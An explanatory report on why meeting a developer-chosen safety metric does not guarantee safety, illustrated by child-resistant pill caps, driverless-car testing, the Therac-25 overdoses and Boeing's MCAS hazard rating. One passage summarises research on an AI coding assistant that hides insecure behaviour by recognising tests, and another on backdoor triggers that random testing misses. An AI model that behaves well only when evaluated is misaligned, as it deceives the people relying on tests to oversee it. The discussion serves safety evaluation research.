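# When a developer-chosen safety metric is met and the system still fails catastrophically

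## What it means for a system to meet a safety target

A safety target is a value that some measurement of a system must meet before the system goes on sale, or for as long as it stays in use. Aircraft makers, drug companies, carmakers and developers of artificial intelligence all use such targets. The measurement may be a rate of crashes per million miles, a calculated probability that a machine will fail, or the share of a chatbot's test answers that reviewers judge safe. Often the organisation that builds the system also picks the measurement, sets the target and decides from the result whether to release the system. Sometimes a system meets its target and still badly hurts people. The measurement, the target or the test may be at fault, and occasionally the harm is due only to chance.

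A *safety metric* is a number meant to show how safe a system is, and the *target* is the value the metric has to reach. Aviation uses nearly the same pair of terms. *Indicating Safety Performance* (Beatty, 2018) quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of a safety performance indicator as a "data-based parameter used for monitoring and assessing safety performance", and of a safety performance target as the planned objective for that indicator. A metric is *developer-chosen* when the organisation that builds or sells the system picks it, either freely or under a rule that leaves the decisive judgement to that organisation.

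### An everyday example: the cap on a pill bottle

US law requires child-resistant packaging for most medicines. The safety metric is the share of children in a test who fail to open the package. According to *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, guidance from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the target is at least 85% after five minutes and at least 80% after the full ten. The Federal Register (1995) described the test at that time. Two hundred children aged 42 to 51 months tried the packages in pairs, and if either child in a pair had not opened the package after five minutes, the tester showed them once how to do it. Under these targets, a package that one child in five opens within ten minutes can still pass.

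Parents care about poisoning, and the timed trial is a *proxy* for it, an easily measured stand-in for the harm. The proxy seems to be useful. The review *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* reports that fatal medicine poisonings among children under five fell by nearly 45% after child-resistant packaging was introduced, though it also describes the packaging as a way to delay a child rather than a complete barrier.

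However, the trial does not cover pills that have been taken out of their packaging. Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues (2020), in *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, questioned 4,496 people who had called five US poison centres because a small child had got at pills unsupervised. Where prescription medicines were involved, 51.5% of the incidents began with pills that had left their original packaging. Adults had moved them to weekly pill organisers or sandwich bags, dropped them, or left them out to take with a meal. This is a *coverage gap*, a situation that occurs in use but not in the tests behind the metric, and a better cap would not close it. Other differences between test and use are harmless or even helpful. For example, 71.6% of the calls concerned children aged two or younger, so the trial tests the cap on older and presumably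 more capable children than those who usually encounter it at home.

The last term is *exposure*, the amount of use over which failures are counted, in hours, miles, patients or conversations. Poison centres took about 540,000 calls about young children and medicines in 2010, and the number of such incidents had risen during the 2000s. That rise alone does not show that caps got worse, because people were also taking more medicines, as Agarwal and colleagues note. Exposure also matters before release, because rare harms take a great deal of use to measure. *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research organisation RAND, calculated that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it kills no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites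 this figure from the RAND work.

### Three decisions behind every target

To set a safety target, somebody has to decide what to measure, what value is good enough, and under which conditions to measure. For pill bottles, the US government made all three choices. Manufacturers certify that their own packages pass, anyone may run the test if they follow the protocol, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) does not approve packages in advance. Developers of newer technologies often make all three choices themselves.

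ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of driver assistance and automated driving, separates choices that are easily confused. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the procedure, in which a developer picks a benchmark to compare the risk with, derives from it a criterion for acceptable risk, and then selects test methods with their own pass and fail values. The criterion does not determine how to test, so two companies could adopt the same limit on injuries and one could check it much more thoroughly than the other.

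*What to measure* includes the rule for counting something as a failure. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a mathematical study of tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models, Kaur (2026) points out that a model has a harm rate only relative to the procedure that measures it. A judge who also flags borderline answers will find a higher rate in the same model. What to measure also includes severity, which a simple count of crashes leaves out. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) accounts for it by multiplying the exposure to each driving scenario, the probability of a crash and its consequences, then adding the results to estimate the risk from a vehicle.

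*What value is good enough* depends on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model or to delay an acceptable one. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is unsafe. Suppose an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one. If the unsafe model fails on one prompt in a hundred, the regulator should require 915 prompts without a failure. If it fails on one in ten thousand, the regulator should require 92,097. A developer who considers delay more harmful will accept much less testing, which is one reason it matters who sets the value.

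The conditions under which a developer measures safety determine how large the coverage gap will be. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the collections may still be close to what a determined attacker would type. But a clean result on one kind of input does not limit the harm from another kind unless there is some reason to think the system behaves similarly on both. Safety engineers for automated vehicles face the same difficulty with unforeseen traffic situations, and *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) calls for an explicit argument that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios will not exceed the limit.

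Being strict about one part of a safety target cannot make up for being careless about another. For example, raising the child-resistance target for pill bottles from 85% to 99% would not protect a child who finds a tablet on the kitchen counter.

### When a pass is informative

Suppose that 10% of candidate systems are unsafe, and that a safe system passes a certain test 95% of the time. How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on a number that developers seldom publish, namely how often an *unsafe* system would pass. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

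P(unsafe, given a pass) = P(unsafe) × P(pass if unsafe) ÷ P(pass)

It is easiest to follow with a thousand systems, of which 100 are unsafe and 900 safe.

| Out of 1,000 candidate systems | If unsafe systems pass 90% of the time | If unsafe systems pass 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 90 | 10 |
| Chance that a system which passed is unsafe | 9.5% | 1.2% |

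Passing the lenient test lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 10% to about 9.5%, which hardly justifies the cost of testing. Passing the demanding test lowers it to about 1.2%. The target, the score and the public announcement could be the same for both tests. An *informative pass* is a met target that an unsafe system would probably have missed.

Statisticians disagree about much of this, including whether to give a hypothesis a prior probability such as the 10% above, but the central idea holds regardless. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, works in a tradition that does without such priors. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), Mayo counts data as evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that probably would have exposed its flaws, if it had any. Mayo calls this probability severity.

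A test can lack severity because it is too small to give much evidence about rare harms, even if it gives good evidence about common ones. Kaur considers a set of 520 prompts on which a model gives no harmful answer. If an unsafe model fails once in a thousand prompts and an acceptable one half as often, this result is 0.77 times as likely from the unsafe model as from the acceptable one. It lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only from the 10% above to about 8%. If both failure rates were ten times higher, the same result would lower that chance from 10% to below 1%.

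Even a large test can miss a dangerous situation that rarely comes up. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses a model that misbehaves only when a trigger is present. If a fraction ε of test inputs contain the trigger, m random tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. For a trigger in one input out of a million, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Unless a test includes the trigger, the unsafe model gives the same answers as the safe one.

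The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that thinks an AI coding assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code. The assistant then passes 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1% of its tasks, including tests, the probability that this one is misaligned falls to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real work and writes only secure code during tests, the probability stays at 50%.

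### What counts as a case

This report counts an event as a case if the developer relied on a number, the system did well on that number, and severe harm still occurred of a kind that people took the number to cover. The number can be a calculated probability, as with the Therac-25 radiation-therapy machine of the 1980s, or the share of test answers that were acceptable, as with the self-harm scores of OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o. The last condition excludes many bad events. For example, if a car with an excellent crash record catches fire while parked, the fire does not count, because nobody had offered the crash rate as a measure of fire risk.

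It is often unclear whether a system met its target, so each case below carries one of three labels. *Documented* means that a public record, such as an accident investigation, a regulator's file or the developer's own publication, shows both the target and a result that reached it. *Alleged* means that a party to a dispute, such as a plaintiff, claims the system met its target, and no independent finding has settled the claim. *Not met* means that the system fell short, or that the developer released it without the result the target called for. The report includes these last cases because people often cite them as examples of a misleading metric when the developer had in fact ignored a sound one. The labels do not cover whether the system caused the harm, which is often the main question in the court cases.

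### Fraud and bad luck

Fraud and a misleading metric can look similar from outside, but they need different remedies. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode until the test was over. The remedy for such fraud is inspection and punishment, since a better metric might have been cheated in the same way. Fraud involves an intention to deceive, but a test can produce the same effect without one. Kovařík and colleagues also describe an experiment with digital organisms, small self-copying programs that evolve. The researchers wanted to keep replication rates low and checked them during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast except during those episodes. Nobody had planned this, so a developer who trusted the test would have been making an honest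 mistake.

A system can also meet its safety target and still fail catastrophically through bad luck. Any target short of perfection allows some harm, and a system that meets it will eventually cause that harm. If a device exactly meets a target of one serious accident per million uses, there is a 39% chance of at least one accident in the first half-million uses.

For this reason, a single accident does not by itself show that a metric was bad, and sometimes it counts in the metric's favour. If the device were ten times as dangerous as its target allows, half a million uses should have caused about five accidents. Exactly one accident in that many uses is nine times as likely from a device that meets its target as from the dangerous one. If the accident had come within the first 10,000 uses, it would have been about nine times as likely from the dangerous device. Kaur derives the same reversal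 for AI tests, where one failure in a long run of prompts is evidence *for* the safer hypothesis if harm is common enough, because an unsafe model would have failed more often.

An accident belongs in the same count as the successes before it. When safety-critical software fails during a trial, engineers may want to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing.

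The supersonic airliner Concorde shows that an accident rate can be a poor measure of safety when it is based on few flights. Concorde entered service in 1976 and had no fatal accident until July 2000, when one crashed after take-off from Paris. That crash gave it the highest rate of fatal events among the airliners that AirSafe Journal listed, 12.5 per million flights. It also had by far the fewest flights, about 80,000 as implied by that rate. Neither the rate of zero before the crash nor the high rate after it was a good estimate of the danger.

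The official *Concorde Accident Report* gives a more informative count, listing 57 burst or deflated tyres over the aircraft's life. Twelve of these damaged the wings or tanks, and six led to holes in the tanks. None had caused a fire. After the worst of them, in Washington in 1979, the manufacturer concluded that tyre bursts were more likely and more serious than its engineers had assumed at certification, and most of the changes it proposed went ahead. Based on trials of what would happen if debris pierced a tank directly, it also judged that the underside of the wing needed no protection. In 2000 a piece of tank about 32 centimetres square broke outwards under pressure from inside, and investigators ruled out a direct puncture by a large object as the cause.

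## 1983–1993: Failure probabilities for the Therac-25 and the limits of testing

The Therac-25 was a radiation-therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had calculated probabilities of a few in a billion, or less, for computer errors that could lead to such an overdose. No official body investigated the accidents as a whole. Leveson and Turner pieced together the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

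The machine treated patients with two kinds of beam. For shallow tumours it used electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper ones it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened these out. The filter absorbs so much radiation that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times as much electron current as electron treatment. If the target and filter are not in place, that current gives the patient an enormous dose. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a lamp for lining up the patient, in which the beam was supposed to stay off.

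The Therac-20, an earlier model, had electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when the equipment was in the wrong place, whatever the computer did. On the Therac-25, AECL left most of this protection to software, which one programmer had written over several years.

### The 1983 fault tree

A fault tree starts from a dangerous event, such as a beam with the wrong energy, and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several unlikely failures is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities. If several must happen together, the analyst multiplies them, assuming that they are independent. In its fault tree of March 1983, AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode". AECL did not justify either number in its report. Leveson and Turner give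 no unit for them, so it is unclear whether they are probabilities per hour or per treatment.

AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any that remained out of the analysis. It also assumed that the computer would make mistakes only because of faulty hardware or random disturbances, such as stray alpha particles. The figure of 10⁻¹¹ was therefore the probability that a hardware problem would make a correct program choose the wrong energy. The figure may have been accurate for that case, but the program contained errors, and the machine relied on it for much of the protection that interlocks had provided on earlier machines.

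The numbers in this case are *documented*, since they come from AECL's own report and letters, but Leveson and Turner mention no target that the probabilities had to reach.

### The six overdoses

AECL installed eleven Therac-25 machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (the rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it, though the Therac-25 overdoses hit smaller areas. The doses below are later estimates, and they are uncertain because clinics that simulated the faults got very different results.

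| Place and date | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of a shoulder and arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would otherwise have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | No figure; probably much lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer and dead tissue; recovered after surgery with minor disability |
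| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications five months later |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Brain injury; died three weeks later |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

The Therac-25 at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident. Leveson's *Medical Devices*, a later account of the case, notes that the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

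### An improvement of "five orders of magnitude"

At Hamilton the machine shut down after five seconds and displayed that it had given no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as was normal practice, and the same thing happened four more times. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected one of the three switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer, because a single wrong signal could make the position ambiguous. It redesigned the system so that the computer could still determine the position if any one switch failed, and it added a software check on the turntable's movement. AECL then wrote to hospitals that its analysis showed the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

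Leveson guesses that AECL started from the failure probability of such a switch, typically 10⁻⁵, and combined it with the other safeguards. This could produce the claimed factor, because if an accident once required one switch failure and now requires two independent ones, its probability falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰.

Even if that calculation was correct, it covered only one route to an overdose. Let *h* be the probability of an overdose from a switch failure and *s* the probability of an overdose from a software fault. When both are small, the total risk is about *h* + *s* before the change and *h*/100,000 + *s* after it. If half the risk came from software, the new switch design only halved the total. For the total to fall by roughly a factor of 100,000, *s* would have to be no more than about a hundred-thousandth of *h*. AECL had no evidence for this because it had left programming errors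 out of its analysis.

The later overdoses came from software faults that perfect switches would not have prevented. At Tyler, the operator entered X-ray mode by mistake, went back to change it to electrons, and finished within eight seconds. The program took about eight seconds to set some of the machine's magnets, and because of a programming error it checked for changes only at the beginning of that period. Another part of the program registered the correction and positioned the turntable for electrons, but the beam settings stayed at their X-ray values. The turntable was where the corrected prescription required, so the switches could not have revealed the error.

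The fault at Yakima in 1987 was in a counter. The program checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero, and each pass through the set-up routine added one to it. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it went back to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at such a moment, with the turntable still in the mirror position, and the full beam came on. The program did not use the switches' signals on that pass, so this could have happened even if the switches were working perfectly. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, thought that the Hamilton overdose probably had the same cause, in which case the new switches did not fix the problem that had prompted them.

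The claimed improvement also made the next accident harder to recognise. After the first Yakima overdose, hospital staff tried to explain the patient's striped burn, including by X-raying her heating pad. They wrote to AECL, which replied on 24 February 1986 that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused the injury. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault, given such an improvement in safety. The first overdose at Tyler came less than four weeks after AECL's letter.

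In September 1986, AECL told the FDA that its planned repairs would improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". The last overdose happened at Yakima before the repairs arrived there, and AECL's quality assurance manager maintained that they would have prevented it. The FDA was not satisfied with fixes to individual software faults and asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final plan also included a circuit, independent of the software, that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse. It works whichever programming error caused the pulse, so nobody has to estimate how likely each error is.

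This kind of protection had already worked on the Therac-20, whose software contained the same data-entry fault as the machine at Tyler. At the University of Chicago, new students who edited treatments in unusual ways sometimes blew the machine's fuses three times a week, but the interlocks kept the beam off and nobody was hurt.

### How much a clean test record can show

AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of Therac-25 users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours of use without a failure would support only a modest claim about the software's reliability.

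Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. Divide *n* hours into very short intervals of length δ. The chance of getting through one interval without a failure is about 1 − λδ, and the chance of getting through all *n*/δ of them is (1 − λδ)^(n/δ). As the intervals become shorter, this approaches e^(−λn). To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

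e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a test of *n* hours would have had a better than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 2,700 hours, it is about one failure in 900 hours. A tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure to bring this bound down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, a level aviation authorities demand for catastrophic failures. That is about 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand machines at once. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles for driverless cars follows from the same formula, with miles in place of hours.

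The rule assumes that the test conditions resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure, but neither is guaranteed. During the first Tyler overdose, the radiation overwhelmed the Therac-25's sensors, and the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested. A US government study also found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. If people notice only one failure in a hundred, an apparently clean record gives an upper bound of 300/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

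### Attempts to get by with less testing

In 1993, the year of Leveson and Turner's article, two other papers argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software had an extremely low failure rate. The first, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, dealt with failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. One example was a test to distinguish a system that fails once in 10 billion hours on average from one that fails ten times as often. With a 5% chance of rejecting the better system and about a 1% chance of accepting the worse one, the test would take 342 years on 10,000 copies.

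Testing a program faster than it runs in normal use helps when it receives inputs rarely. A flight-control program may receive ten inputs a second, or 36,000 in an hour of flight. A program that handles one input a month has far fewer to get right. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each input took a tenth of a second to test, 16 days could be enough for the slower program, compared with more than a million years for the flight-control program. But they added that slow systems usually take longer to test per input, and that systems this slow don't normally control physical processes in real time.

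Another approach is to find and fix faults, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if this trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. For each of the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

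Frequent faults show up first and leave the rare ones behind. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives an example from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

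### Starting from a belief about the system

The 3/*n* rule uses only the test record. Engineers usually know more than that, and Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to calculate how much this extra knowledge could contribute.

They began with an observer who does not know the failure rate and treats all values as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will survive another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The system therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has, so it must run for a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of surviving another billion. The observer's 95% upper bound on the failure rate is again 3/*t*₀, so the gap between what testers can do and what they need to show does not depend on which school of statistics they follow.

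An observer who already has a favourable opinion of the system needs less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the requirement is a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and the system has run for a thousand hours without failing. To reach 50% after this test, an observer must have put the chance at 45.8% beforehand, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

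### How much other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini did not claim that extremely reliable software was impossible. They mentioned the Bell telephone exchanges in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But that record came only from using very many copies of the system. A developer making such a claim before release has to rely on other evidence.

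If a development method has produced *n* sufficiently reliable products out of *n*, and the observer initially knew nothing about its success rate, the probability that the next product will also succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini considered this estimate optimistic. It applies only if the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody had a convincing measure of similarity for software. Most methods also had little record of success.

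One form of redundancy is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and have the system follow the majority. If each version fails on one run in a million and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, the system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour, and testing cannot determine the actual rate. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

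Knight and Leveson also found direct evidence against independence when they ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Far more of the versions' errors coincided than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that redundancy makes systems more reliable, but by much less than multiplying failure probabilities would imply.

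Engineers can prove mathematically that a program matches its specification, but the proof may contain an error, and the specification may not match the real world. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem in that category.

The Therac-25 illustrates the weakness of prior use as evidence of safety. AECL reused routines from the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, both of which had been in clinical use. The Therac-20's interlocks had hidden the effects of its data-entry fault, so its clean record reflected the whole machine and not only the software. Leveson and Turner wrote that safety is a quality of the system in which the software operates. Prior use is stronger evidence when a new version differs only slightly from an old one and the parts interact in simple ways, but Littlewood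 and Strigini noted that a repair can introduce new faults.

Combining these kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them alone. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that it could support "slightly higher" claims than were then possible, but they did not expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety systems.

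### What to do with the numbers

Engineers drew different conclusions from these results. Butler and Finelli thought the field could either relax its requirements or give up on showing by experiment that software meets them, and they found neither option attractive. Some practitioners rejected failure probabilities for software altogether because they thought using them made it easy for engineers to deceive themselves. Others argued that aviation regulators were right to certify software on the basis of good practice, since nobody could demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

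Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the dispute and rejected both positions. They argued that choosing between two sets of good practices means judging which is more likely to prevent accidents, which is a judgement about probability. They also denied having set a universal limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what engineers can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With so many tests, the main doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the checking program detects wrong answers.

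Because good practice aims to remove all faults, they did begin to treat it as evidence that a program is perfect rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. If there is a 99% chance that a program has no faults, the chance that it will ever fail is at most 1%, however long it runs. An engineer can state that confidence openly, whereas a bare figure of 10⁻⁹ leaves it out. But somebody still has to justify the 99%, and Littlewood and Strigini found that the industry had collected little evidence on how often its methods succeed. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed at most one failure in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed for an earlier reactor, Sizewell B.

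## 2012–2020: The Boeing 737 MAX and the hazard class given to MCAS

Aviation regulators require a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours for failures that would probably destroy the aircraft, and allow milder failures to happen more often. The required reliability of a system therefore depends on the *hazard class* of its failure, which is a judgement of how bad that failure would be. Boeing chose the class for MCAS, a new software function on its 737 MAX airliner, on the assumption that pilots would quickly correct any malfunction. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a faulty sensor set off MCAS. All 346 people on board died.

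### What MCAS did

The MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines. A wing stalls and loses lift if its *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes too large. When the MAX's angle of attack was already high, the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up further. Boeing added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

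The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, described MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, it started again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to flip two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor. They then had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

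The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS would repeatedly push the nose down while the aircraft was flying normally. Boeing had built a more cautious version for a military tanker, the KC-46. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that the tanker's version used at least two sensors and pushed the nose down only once per activation, and that pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

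### How the class sets the target

The table shows the conventional limits for the three most serious classes. The last column gives the number of failures each limit would allow in a fleet flying 10 million hours a year.

| Hazard class | Expected effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Failures allowed in 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | 100 |
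| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 (one in a century) |

The class also determines what evidence a manufacturer needs. By the 3/*n* rule, 300,000 hours without a failure would support the limit for a major failure, while the limit for a catastrophic one would take 3 billion hours. The requirements also forbid any design in which a single fault, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophic failure. Because Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as major, it only had to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, that the systems behind MCAS met the requirements for that class. The House committee notes that the rating was not severe enough to require a second sensor.

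When pilots are expected to correct a failure, its hazard class depends on how many of them will succeed. The crash rate is the failure rate multiplied by the share of crews who do not correct the failure. A major failure may happen at most once in 100,000 hours. At that rate, no more than one crew in 10,000 can fail to correct it if crashes are to stay within the limit of one in a billion hours. Rating a false activation of MCAS as major therefore meant assuming that nearly every crew would correct it.

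### How Boeing arrived at "major"

Boeing tested this claim in an engineering simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would, and pilots assessed the result. The pilots could see the trim wheel beside them turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to assess their response to the movement regardless of its cause, so it did not simulate the faults that might set off MCAS, such as a falsely high sensor reading.

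This left out much of what a crew would experience. A false high reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and it corrupts the speed and altitude shown on one side of the cockpit, which triggers further alerts. Neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these effects. This was a coverage gap, as defined above, and a serious one because a false high reading was an obvious way for the malfunction to occur.

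Boeing also assumed, as it did for all its models, that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and could counter it with normal use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It expected them to re-trim the aircraft immediately by resetting the stabiliser to relieve the force on the column. If the movement continued, it expected them to treat it as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault that airline pilots train for, and use the cutout switches.

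### A slow reaction in the simulator

Boeing had early evidence that some pilots might not react quickly. In an email of 1 November 2012, which the House committee obtained, a Boeing engineer described simulator trials of a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn. One test pilot, helped by good crew teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and found the outcome catastrophic, because the aircraft had gained too much speed to recover. The engineer asked whether Boeing could rely on trained pilots to respond fast enough and rate the failure as hazardous, or should assume that some would be too slow and rate it as catastrophic.

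Boeing rated the same MCAS malfunction "major" in the normal range of airline flying and "hazardous" in a wider range that includes demanding turns. The slow reaction occurred in the wider range, so it did not directly contradict the "major" rating. But both ratings assumed a quick response, and the slow reaction came from test pilots in a simulator without the distracting alerts. If only one crew in 10,000 failed to cope, the chance of seeing such a failure in two attempts would be about one in 5,000. Two trials in a demanding manoeuvre are far too few to estimate the real share of crews who would fail, but they were a good reason to test more pilots.

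Six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the finding about the slow reaction. Neither the House committee nor Boeing could find a record that anyone had reported it to the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer of the MAX, told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS, he did not know about the slow reaction, or that the system relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

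### A more powerful MCAS in the same class

MCAS originally worked only at high speeds, in conditions airline pilots seldom meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and Boeing concluded that the hazard class had not changed.

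Boeing did not repeat the rest of the analysis. In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, quoted by the House committee, it acknowledged that it had finished its study of single and multiple failures before the redesign and had not revisited it. Its hazard table still gave the earlier limits on MCAS. Boeing had identified a false reading from one sensor as a possible failure but, on the basis of "engineering judgment", had not analysed it in that study.

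In December 2015, an engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA is the angle of attack). In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly undone a test pilot's corrections in flight, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Someone else pointed out that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up badly out of trim, but did not consider this a safety problem. A review meeting decided that no redesign was needed. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also judged repeated false activations to be no worse than a single one. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that two uncorrected activations made the control column too heavy to move.

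The House committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted. This count does not give a failure rate, which would require the number of hours flown, but it shows that engineers could expect such faults in service.

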